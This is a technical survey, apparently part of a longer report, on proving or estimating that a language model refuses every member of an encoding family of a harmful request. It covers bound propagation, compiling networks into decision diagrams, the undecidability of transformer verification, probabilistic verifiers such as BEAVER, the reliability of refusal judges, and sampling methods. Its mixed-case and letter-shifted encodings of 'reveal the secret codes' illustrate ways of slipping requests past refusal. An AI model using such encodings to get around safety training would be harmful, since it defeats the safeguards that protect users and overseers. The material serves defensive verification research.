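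Some failures were real, however. Several of the toxic sentences used to build the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds, so any box that includes the vector of one of these sentences contains a failure, however tightly it fits. Ordinary testing on the same sentences would also have found these failures, so the result doesn't show whether boxes would work for a classifier that blocks every sentence in the sample.

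Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian mixtures, combinations of bell-shaped distributions, to the vectors and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would block. At the standard threshold, the shares were 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 55 per cent for BERT. At the lower threshold, they were 98, 80 and 100 per cent. These figures depend on how well the fitted distributions match real prompts, and points in them may not correspond to texts either.

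Even a box without failures would protect only against prompts whose vectors fall inside it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained the vectors of only 23 per cent of the toxic sentences that Kezins and colleagues held out for testing, and the smaller boxes at most 28 per cent. To use this method for "reveal the secret codes" in mixed case, a tester would have to show that the vectors of all 1,048,576 strings lie inside the box. Running the transformer on every string would show this, but it would also give every score directly. The alternative is to carry bounds through the whole transformer, which Kezins and colleagues do not do.

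## Compiling the model instead of the inputs

Bound propagation leaves the model as it is and encloses its inputs in a region. A tester could instead turn the model's verdicts into a diagram. Let $A$ be the set of strings that the model answers rather than refuses. The universal claim holds exactly when no string lies both in the encoding family and in $A$:

$$D \cap A = \varnothing.$$

If $A$ has a small diagram that reads the characters in the same order as the diagram for $D$, the tester can use Bryant's procedure for intersections to determine whether the claim is true, without running the model. The number of steps is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes.

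For example, suppose a toy model refuses "reveal the secret codes" in every mixture of upper and lower case, except when a word contains three capitals in a row. An automaton with four states can reproduce this behavior. Three states record the length of the current run of capitals (zero, one or two), and the fourth records that a run of three has occurred. The tester walks through this automaton and the diagram for the family together. If the family allows at most two capitals, there are at most 4 × 66 = 264 pairs of nodes, and the walk never reaches a pair with the fourth state. This proves that the toy model refuses all 211 strings. If every letter may be upper or lower case, the walk covers 81 pairs and reaches the fourth state with "REVeal the secret codes", which disproves the claim that the model refuses every string. Counting paths also shows that the toy model answers exactly 723,328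 of the 1,048,576 strings.

A real model's verdicts may have an equally small diagram, since a model that refuses the whole family gives every string in it the same verdict. But it is hard to derive the diagram from the weights without first running the model on every string. Researchers have done this for small networks whose internal signals have only two values.

### From a neuron to a counting rule

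In a binarised neural network, every weight and every signal between neurons is +1 or −1. A neuron multiplies each input $x_j$ by its weight $a_j$, which gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs agree with their weights, the products add up to $m - (n - m) = 2m - n$. The network then shifts and rescales this sum, and the neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least zero. Because the sum is a whole number, all the real-valued adjustments amount to comparing it with a whole-number threshold $C$. If the scaling factor is positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

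$$m \ge k, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{n + C}{2} \right\rceil.$$

A negative factor reverses the comparison. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two inputs, weights of +1 and −1, and five real-valued parameters. The parameters give the threshold $C = -1$, so $k = 1$, and the neuron outputs +1 whenever $x_1$ is +1 or $x_2$ is −1.

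*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) turns such a counting rule into a BDD whose nodes form a grid with $k$ rows and $n - k + 1$ columns. A path starts in the top left corner and moves one row down for each input that agrees with its weight and one column to the right for each input that disagrees. If it leaves the grid at the bottom, $k$ inputs have agreed and it ends at 1. If it leaves on the right, the count can no longer reach $k$ and it ends at 0. A neuron with 100 inputs and $k = 50$ needs 50 × 51 = 2,550 nodes to cover all 2^100 possible inputs.

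When the weights differ in size, the diagram has to track a weighted sum instead of a count. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) show that with whole-number weights the diagram needs on the order of $n \times W$ nodes, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Real-valued weights must first be rounded, and each extra decimal digit kept makes $W$ about ten times larger. They tested this on single neurons that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 256-pixel images. Accuracy was about 97.8 per cent with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

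A whole layer is harder to compile than a single neuron because its diagram must track all the neurons' counts at once. After 50 inputs, one neuron can have at most 51 different counts, but 100 neurons can have an enormous number of combinations of counts. BDD4BNN, the program that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built, limits the diagram's growth by starting from the diagram of the permitted inputs. It computes which signals the first layer can produce for these inputs, compiles the second layer only for those signals, and continues in this way to the output. It produces one diagram for each label, containing the permitted inputs that receive that label.

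### Results for image classifiers

The table shows results for BDD4BNN on networks that recognise handwritten digits in black-and-white images. The first five rows cover every possible image. The last two cover all images that differ from a given image in at most four and at most six pixels, respectively, which is the same type of rule as "at most two capitals". The times and node counts in those two rows are averages over ten given images.

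| Pixels, then neurons per layer | Accuracy | Images covered | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 20, 10 | 12.2% | 512 | almost none | 288 |
| 16, 32, 10 | 28.6% | 65,536 | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 25.1% | 65,536 | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 27.1% | 6.9 × 10^10 | 3 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64, 10, 10 | 49.2% | 1.8 × 10^19 | over 8 hours, stopped | – |
| 100, 100, 10 | 75.2% | 4,087,976 | 11 minutes | 1,575,722 |
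| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 88.2% | 3.2 × 10^14 | 4 minutes | 2,881,468 |

The smallest networks are not much better than guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time. For the network with 100 pixels, brute force would probably have been faster than the diagram. The network has 11,000 weights, so running it on about 4.1 million images takes about 45 billion additions, which an ordinary processor can do in less than a minute.

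The diagram is clearly useful for the last network, because nobody could run 3.2 × 10^14 images one by one. For eight of the ten given images, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proved that no change of up to six pixels alters the label. The tester wants the same kind of guarantee for refusal, one that covers every member of a compactly described set. However, the largest network in the study has only about 47,000 weights, and GPT-2 small has about 2,600 times as many parameters. The computing resources needed depended more on the number of neurons per layer than on the number of layers. With up to six changed pixels, BDD4BNN ran out of memory on all ten images for both networks that have 100 neurons in the first layer.

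A finished diagram also gives exact counts, which can be used to test statistical methods. An earlier program, NPAQ, estimates how many images in a set a network misclassifies. With the settings used, each estimate should have had at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, but only 89 of 115 estimates (77 per cent) were that close.

Shi and colleagues compiled networks into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a generalisation of BDDs that can branch on conditions involving several variables at once. One of their networks distinguished zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel images with 98.7 per cent accuracy. Its SDD covered all 2^256 possible images with only 5,900 nodes. Using the SDD, they found that three white pixels were enough to make the network output "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels were. They could therefore draw a convincing "1" around those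 three pixels, and the network labelled the image a zero.

They also compared two networks trained to distinguish ones from twos. The networks had similar accuracies, 98.2 and 96.9 per cent, but changing the first network's answer took an average of 11.8 pixel changes across all possible images, compared with only 3.6 for the second.

The design of these networks helps explain why the diagrams are so small. The final neuron takes its input from a three-by-three grid of cells. Each cell depends on a five-by-five patch of pixels, and adjacent patches overlap by only one row or column. The diagram can therefore test most of the pixels in one patch before moving on to the next.

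#### Asking one question with a SAT solver

A tester who only wants to know whether a claim holds for every input may not need the whole diagram. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. Narodytska and colleagues wrote a whole binarised network as a formula, added the permitted changes to an image, and used the solver to search for a changed image that the network labels wrongly. If the solver proves that there is none, the network labels every permitted version of the image correctly. The solver reached an answer in between 104 and 196 of 200 cases, depending on the images and the size of the changes.

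The formula grows only moderately with the network, while a diagram for the same function can be far larger. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters*, a 2018 paper on the sizes of such representations, generalises earlier proofs that every ordered BDD for some short formulas is exponentially large. But with a formula, the hard computation starts only when the tester asks a question, so a diagram is better for counting failures or asking many questions about the same network.

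*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made the solver much faster by having it handle counting rules directly and by training networks to suit it. In one case, penalising large thresholds in the counting rules during training cut the average solving time for a seven-layer network from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, but also lowered its accuracy on unchanged digits from 98.9 to 96.3 per cent. Across the paper's main experiments, a check took 0.015 to 0.18 seconds per image, which was 338 to 2,441 times faster than an exact verifier on ordinary networks with the same layout. Binarised networks also avoid the rounding problem, since the solver and the running network can use the same whole-number arithmetic.

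As with ARC, these speeds depend on the developer training the network for verification. Two later papers on exact methods study systems very different from a chatbot. They are *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), which concerns an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### Why transformers resist compilation

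Transformers lack the features that keep these diagrams small. Their signals are many-bit numbers instead of single bits. Attention connects every position with all earlier ones, whereas each cell in Shi and colleagues' network depends on a small patch. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, and Bryant's result on multiplication suggests that this step alone could make a diagram too large to build.

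Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove more generally that some transformers are doubly exponentially smaller than any automaton that gives the same answers. The transformers they study give a yes-or-no answer for inputs of any length and store each number in a fixed number of bits. Each attention head copies the vector from the single position with the highest score, and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost position in a tie.

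Their proof uses transformers that recognise records of counting. A simple version accepts only strings of the form

$$0000\,a_1\,\#\;0001\,a_2\,\#\;0010\,a_3\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,a_{16}\,\#,$$

where the symbols $a_i$ also have to follow certain rules about which may stand next to each other. At each "#", an attention head looks back to the previous "#" and checks that the number has increased by one. With four binary digits, an accepted string has 16 blocks of six characters. With $n$ digits, it has $2^n$ blocks, but the transformer grows only polynomially with $n$.

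The full construction puts many such records one after another, as the rows of a table. Another head finds the block with the same number in the previous row, so the transformer can also check the columns. The rows can then describe the successive steps of a computer with $2^n$ memory cells that counts through all the values its memory can hold. The shortest accepted string therefore has a length of at least

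$$2^{2^n},$$

which is already about 1.8 × 10^19 for $n = 6$. An automaton that accepts any string at all accepts one no longer than its number of states, because it could skip any loop. The equivalent automaton therefore needs at least about $2^{2^n}$ states.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. If the transformer accepts the requests that a model would comply with, this amounts to deciding whether any input gets past refusal. The hardness proof depends on transformers that can maintain huge counters, so they suggest looking for types of transformers that can't. They leave open whether transformers with fixed precision and ordinary softmax attention, which averages over many positions, can be equally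 compact.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the same question for encoders, transformers that read a whole input and then accept or reject it. In their main construction, the input describes a triangle of tiles, and the encoder accepts it only if neighbouring tiles match. No algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of tiles allows such a triangle of some size, so none can decide in general whether an encoder accepts at least one input.

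The answer depends on how the transformer calculates and how long the input may be. NEXPTIME in the table is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Hardmax attention averages only over the positions with the highest score.

| Attention | Numbers | Input length | Does the transformer accept any input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardmax | exact, or with precision that grows slowly with length | any | undecidable |
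| softmax or hardmax, with a repeating code for positions | fixed number of bits | any | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| arbitrary code for positions | fixed number of bits | any | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| one position per head, looking backwards or forwards | fixed number of bits | any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| any computable type | any | at most a given limit | decidable |

The fourth row comes from Bergsträßer and colleagues, and the others come from Sälzer and colleagues, whose undecidability and hardness proofs use hardmax. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, a later proof from 2026 shows that the question is also undecidable for softmax attention if precision is unlimited.

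Most of these obstacles disappear for a fixed encoding family. Every string has a limited length, so the claim is decidable, although it remains NP-hard in general even when the family has a small diagram. The doubly exponential lower bound doesn't apply, because its proof relies on extremely long strings. Counting only the letters, any division of the 1,048,576 mixed-case strings into refused and answered ones has a diagram with at most 131,349 nodes. This is because there are only 65,536 different prefixes of 16 letters, and after 17 letters only eight endings remain, which can be assigned verdicts in 2^8 = 256 ways. For a sentence of 60 letters, the same argument gives an upper bound of 3.6 × 10^16 nodes.

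These theorems also apply only to methods that always reach the right answer, so they don't rule out bound propagation, which may fail to prove a true claim.

### Replacing the model with a simpler one

If the model itself is too hard to compile, a tester can build a simpler substitute and check that instead. Let $g(x)$ be the substitute's value for $P(x)$, the probability that the response to $x$ passes the refusal test. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every string in the family, then

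$$\min_{x \in D} P(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in D} g(x) - \varepsilon.$$

If the required probability is 0.999 and the substitute's lowest value is 0.9995, the gap must be at most 0.0005 on every string. A small average gap is not enough, because with 1,048,576 strings, an average gap of one in a million still allows the substitute to be completely wrong about one of them.

Agarwal and colleagues give an error bound for the weighted automaton they propose to extract from a one-layer transformer. They limit the table of prefixes and endings behind this automaton to strings up to a length $L$, and approximate it with one of rank $r$, which is also the automaton's number of states. If the approximation changes the table by at most $\eta$, measured by the largest factor by which the difference can stretch a vector, every string $w$ up to length $L$ satisfies

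$$|f_A(w) - f(w)| \le C\,\eta,$$

where $f$ is the transformer's function and $f_A$ the automaton's. The factor $C$ grows polynomially with $L$, $r$ and the size of the alphabet, but they don't calculate it.

Filling the table takes more work than checking the family directly. The running example uses 23 different characters and has a length of 23, so the table would need more than 10^31 rows. A tester could restrict it to the family, with the 1,024 forms of the first ten letters as rows and the 1,024 forms of the last ten as columns, but filling its 1,048,576 entries would mean running the model on every string in the family. Sampling the entries would take fewer runs but leave $\eta$ unknown. Even an accurate automaton would give only a sum over the family in one pass, not the minimum.

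Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a given automaton. The test adds up the differences in probability over all strings. A string that the model almost never writes hardly affects this total, but a user can type it as a prompt. The test also needs a number of samples nearly proportional to the number of strings up to the chosen length.

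Hidden Markov models, a special case of weighted automata, have the same limitation. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produces a token at each step. A tester can compute the family's total probability under this model exactly, but that proves nothing about the transformer the model approximates without a bound on the difference between the two.

An older method for binarised networks, by Shih and colleagues, produces a BDD that matches the network on the whole input set. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method learns the BDD by running the network on selected inputs, and a SAT solver then checks whether the two agree. If they disagree, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and learning continues. For a final diagram with $n$ nodes and $m$ variables, the method takes about $6n^2 + n \log m$ runs of the network and $n$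 solver checks. It took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons.

For a diagram of 24 nodes, this would take about 3,600 runs, which is easy even for a large language model. The obstacle is checking that the learned diagram matches the model. If the diagram marks every string as refused, this check amounts to proving the original universal claim, and no SAT solver can do that for a large transformer. A substitute for the model can still suggest which encodings to try, and a single response from the real model is enough to confirm a failure.

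## Bounding and sampling refusal over the family

A verifier for an image classifier has to show that one label stays the same for every permitted input. Refusal is harder to verify because it concerns a whole response, which can run to hundreds of tokens. The response is also usually sampled at random, so the same encoding may get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The verdict changed between random seeds for an average of 7.8 per cent of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1.

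For a model that samples its responses, we must prove that $P(x) \ge \theta$ for every string $x$ in the family, where $P(x)$ is the probability that the response to $x$ passes the refusal test $R$. Such a proof is evidence of refusal only to the extent that $R$ identifies refusals correctly.

### How reliable refusal tests are

People do not fully agree on what counts as a refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), raters labelled 300 model responses and agreed on refusal in 90.3 per cent of them. Automatic judges, which are language models that classify responses, reach similar levels on easy material. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three judges agreed with the main refusal detector on 94 to 95 per cent of 3,498 responses to harmless requests. Agreement on whether responses to harmful requests complied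 was lower, at 85 to 91 per cent of 467 responses.

Responses that mix refusal with other content cause many of the errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless related material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. A response can also open with a warning and then comply, and a test that only looks for "I can't help" at the beginning could mistake it for a refusal.

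Judges do much worse on responses to deliberate attempts to get around safety training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. Combining them did not solve the problem, since on some types of request they were almost unanimously wrong. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result applies to doubtful cases rather than to refusal tests in general. Judges are also less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit content such as violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

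The tester also has to decide what $R$ tests for. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* use five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. The last three count as harmful. Encodings add another type of response, because a model that can't decode "sfwfbm uif tfdsfu dpeft" may reply that the text is meaningless, which is harmless but not clearly a refusal. Zhou and colleagues have their judge decide separately whether the response declines and whether it provides usable harmful content. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separate verdicts for refusal, harmless compliance and harm. In its human study, automatic judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did.

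Even a tiny error rate in the judge matters for a universal claim. Suppose a model refuses all 1,048,576 mixed-case forms of "reveal the secret codes", and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 100,000. There will be about ten false failures, and the claim will be false relative to that judge. Missing a real failure is worse, because it can make a false claim look proved. The judge must also be deterministic. *The Instability of Safety* checked verdicts with a second judge run at the default temperature of 1.0, so that judge could give different verdicts on the same response.

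### Bounding the probability for one string

BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes a lower and an upper bound on $P(x)$ for a single prompt. It explores the possible responses and stores them in a trie. The root is the empty response, each edge adds a token, and each node $s$ has the probability $\mu(s)$ that the model's response begins with $s$.

The leaves of this trie form the *frontier*. Each leaf is a complete response that passes the test, a complete response that fails it, or an unresolved branch. The probabilities of all leaves add up to 1, so

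$$P_{\text{LB}} = \sum_{\text{passing}} \mu(s), \qquad P_{\text{UB}} = P_{\text{LB}} + \sum_{\text{unresolved}} \mu(s) = 1 - \sum_{\text{failing}} \mu(s).$$

The tester computes the lower bound by counting every unresolved branch as a fail, and the upper bound by counting every one as a pass. The bounds start at 0 and 1 and can only move towards each other, so the tester can stop at any time and still have sound bounds.

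At each step, BEAVER picks the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the leaf is a complete response, BEAVER applies the test, which requires no forward pass. Otherwise, it runs the model once and adds a new leaf for every possible next token.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for a command to list the files in a folder. A response fails if it contains certain other commands, such as "rm", which deletes files. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12, and three other options share the remaining 0.13. BEAVER expands "ls" first and continues with the most probable branches. After eight forward passes, the frontier looks like this:

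| Leaves | Total probability |
|---|---|
| three complete responses that pass | 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58 |
| one complete response that fails | 0.09 |
| unresolved branches, each with at most 0.06 | 0.33 |

The probability of passing therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. BEAVER stops here because the tester has chosen a tolerance of 0.08, so branches with a probability of 0.08 or less may stay unresolved. In this example, no later token can undo a failure, so BEAVER can also reject a branch as soon as a forbidden command appears. This saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

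BEAVER always expands the most probable branch. A branch is never more probable than the shorter one it extends. If an unfinished response has a probability above the tolerance, so do all its beginnings, and any verifier has to expand them all. BEAVER expands exactly these branches. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that no verifier that starts from an empty trie and expands one branch per forward pass can reach the tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. In their tests, two other selection rules needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many passes. The theorem does not cover the time needed to decide whether $P(x)$ is above some threshold, since a verifier that happened to try failing branches early could decide sooner.

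#### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a basic request with adversarial instructions. They called a prompt risky if the upper bound was below 0.9, safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9, and open otherwise. Each row of the table adds up the results for all five models, for a total of 1,500 model-prompt pairs.

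| A response fails if it contains | Maximum tokens | Risky | Safe | Open | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a leaked email address | 16 | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| insecure code | 32 | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| toxic text | 32 | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

BEAVER was compared with a verifier that draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the different ones. The sampling verifier's bounds are also sound, but each draw takes one forward pass per token, and a repeated response adds nothing to the total. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky, while the sampling verifier used 4.4 times as many forward passes. On insecure code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many. For leaked addresses, both methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes.

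A proof of refusal needs prompts certified as safe, and BEAVER certified only about one in seven on the two tasks with longer responses. Adversarial instructions make this a hard test, but refusals themselves are also hard to certify. One experiment used two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On the toxicity task, the first model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 103 cases, and BEAVER certified the answer as safe in only 45 of them. The second model's reasoning ended in refusal in 301 cases, and BEAVER certified only 1. Wadhwa and colleagues explain that a refusal can continue in many wordings, each with a probability below the tolerance.

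For example, suppose a model always refuses, but its refusal has ten places where two wordings are equally likely. The model then has 1,024 possible refusals, each with a probability of about 0.00098. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER leaves all of them unresolved, so the lower bound stays at 0 although the true probability is 1. A smaller tolerance solves this case but generally takes much more computation. For one model on the code task, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126, and 99 of the 300 prompts were still unresolved.

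A refusal test that checks only the start of a response would avoid the problem, because the verifier could stop exploring there. But the test would also pass responses that refuse and then comply, so the bound would be tighter but the property it covers would be less meaningful.

Less random sampling also helps. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the toxicity task for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using different settings:

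| Setting | Risky | Safe | Open | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| temperature 1, all tokens | 52 | 144 | 104 | 558 |
| temperature 0.7, only the most probable tokens | 45 | 234 | 21 | 304 |
| greedy decoding | 31 | 269 | 0 | 17 |

These certificates cover only the setting the tester checked. Some prompts pass under greedy decoding but are risky at temperature 1. Rounding errors in the model's probabilities also carry over into the bounds. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran the same check twice, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed.

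### Bounds that leave out part of the probability

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same tree of responses for harmful ones. They rank branches by probability and by how closely the model's internal vectors resemble those of known harmful responses. A wrong ranking doesn't make the result unsound, because the probabilities of the harmful responses found so far always add up to a lower bound on the true probability of harm. The method assumes that a response with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, so it can't use tests that count a response as harmless if it later corrects itself.

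With only 1,000 generated tokens per run, the method found harmful responses that random sampling missed. In four experiments, its lower bounds on harm ranged from zero to about 0.0000013. A positive bound confirms only that harm is possible, which is almost always true under plain sampling. To refute $P(x) \ge 0.999$, the lower bound on harm would have to exceed 0.001. The method provides no upper bound on harm, so it can never certify a prompt as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues gave the method and BEAVER the same budget on 50 prompts per task. On the toxicity task, the method certified 6 and 20 prompts as risky for two models, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47.

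*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a standard tool for checking systems that behave randomly. The program LLMCHECKER turns the possible continuations of a text into a Markov chain, a network in which each state is the text so far and each transition has a fixed probability. The tester writes the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express statements such as "the probability that the text ever becomes biased is below 1 per cent" or "the text stays readable throughout". The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability for the chain.

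To limit the size of the chain, LLMCHECKER keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping when their probabilities add up to $\alpha$ or it has kept $k$ tokens. All other tokens lead to a single end state. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a chain of five tokens may cover as little as $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ of the total probability, or less if the limit $k$ applies first. The result is exact for the reduced chain but not for the model. In one comparison over two tokens, the probability of text that leans male was 0.005 with up to 32,000 tokens per step and 0.004 with nine. A verifier could make such results sound by counting the end state's probability as unresolved, as BEAVER does with the tokens it discards.

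The chains also grow quickly. For Mistral-7B, five tokens produced about 255,000 states, and building and checking the chain took more than 13 hours. Most experiments covered five tokens and none covered more than ten, but most refusals are longer.

### From one string to the family

Each BEAVER run gives bounds for only one prompt, so a proof for a family requires a separate run for each string. Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 prompts in just under 25 minutes, running 32 at a time on one graphics card, or two for the largest model. At 12 prompts per minute, the 1,048,576 mixed-case forms of the running example would take about 61 days. With five forms for each letter, the family would take about 15 million years. These times apply to responses of at most 32 tokens.

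Combining the diagram with the trie of responses doesn't change this much, because every response still follows a different prompt. The number of forward passes for the responses is therefore the sum over all strings,

$$\sum_{x \in D} \bigl|\{\, s : s \text{ is unfinished and } \mu_x(s) > \varepsilon \,\}\bigr|,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\mu_x(s)$ is the probability that the response to $x$ begins with $s$. At the average for the toxicity task, this comes to about 560 million passes. For Qwen3-4B, greedy decoding would need about 18 million.

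Besides taking time, the check leaves the universal claim undecided if even one string is open. The tester would have to repeat the check for each open string with a smaller tolerance, and some might stay open within any realistic budget.

### Drawing strings from the diagram

Testing a random sample takes far less time. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 strings uniformly from the diagram, using the path counts, and the model refuses all of them under greedy decoding. The number of failures in such a sample follows a binomial distribution, from which the tester can calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the family that fails. If $k$ of $n$ strings fail, the upper end $\bar p$ of the interval solves

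$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \bar p^{\,j} (1-\bar p)^{n-j} = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. At this value of $\bar p$, the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer is 2.5 per cent. The lower end solves the same equation with the sum running from $k$ to $n$. The interval does not rely on the normal approximation, so it remains valid for very rare failures. But the tester must choose the number of draws in advance. Someone who keeps drawing until the result looks good no longer has the stated confidence.

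With no failures, the equation reduces to $\bar p = 1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/2$, which gives

$$\bar p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0998\%.$$

With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 0.1 per cent of the family fails, or about 1,047 strings. The two-sided formula that Nazeri and colleagues use gives an upper limit of about 1,289. If three of the 3,000 sampled strings had failed, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.29 per cent, or roughly 200 to 3,100 strings.

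If the model samples its responses and the tester draws only one per string, the limit of 0.1 per cent applies instead to the average probability of failure over the family. About 1,000 strings might always fail, or every string might fail once in 1,000 attempts. The tester can distinguish these cases by drawing many responses for each string or by computing bounds with BEAVER. At the speed above, running BEAVER on all 3,000 strings would take a little over four hours. If it certified every string as safe at the threshold $\theta$, the tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of the family has $P(x) < \theta$. The tester would have to count any undecided string as a failure.

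Statistical claims tolerate errors in the refusal test better than universal claims do. Suppose a judge misses 42 per cent of harmful responses, as in the study of responses to harmless prompts in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. If the misses are unrelated to which string was drawn, the tester can correct for them by dividing the upper limit on the failure rate by 0.58. If 3,000 draws show no failures, the corrected limit is about 0.17 per cent of the family.

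#### Why uniform draws do not model an attacker

Most uniformly drawn strings look nothing like the ones people type. In the running example, 98.8 per cent of the family has between 5 and 15 capitals. The 211 strings with at most two capitals, which include the ordinary spelling, make up 0.02 per cent, so a sample of 3,000 contains 0.6 of them on average. A model that complied with all 211 would still have more than an even chance of passing the test. The tester can avoid this gap by compiling these strings into a separate diagram, running all of them, and sampling from the rest.

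A limit on the share of strings that the model fails to refuse does not bound the chance that someone looking for a failure will find one, because they do not draw strings uniformly. They can choose each attempt based on the last response, and they need only one success.

One response to this problem is sampling from a distribution that resembles attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues made populations of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts by combining basic requests with generated adversarial instructions. They drew 300 prompts from each population, verified them with BEAVER, and calculated Clopper–Pearson intervals for the share that BEAVER would certify as risky. With 95 per cent confidence for each task, the risky share was at least 42 per cent for leaked email addresses, 27 per cent for insecure code and 14 per cent for toxic text. The paper's introduction incorrectly gives 42 per cent as the minimum for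 every task and model.

Open prompts count as not risky in this calculation, so the lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end isn't an upper bound. The certificates can therefore show that a model is often unsafe, but not that it is usually safe. They also apply only to that set of instructions, and an attacker may write new ones.

### Estimating rare failures

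When failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, a tester can make them more frequent and correct for this afterwards. In Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the method is importance sampling. They draw responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ from an altered model $Q$ that produces harmful text more often, and weight each one by how much less likely it is under the original model $P$:

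$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(s_i \mid x)}{Q(s_i \mid x)}\, h(s_i),$$

where $h(s_i)$ is 1 if a judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise. For example, if a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one, it appears in about one draw in ten, and each appearance counts as 0.001. On average this gives the correct value of 0.0001. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

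Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one response per request can miss harmful responses. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Some of this increase may be due to judge error. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one in a sample of 10,000 about 63 per cent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that many of the responses flagged by the same judge were rated harmless by people, though that paper used a lower cut-off.

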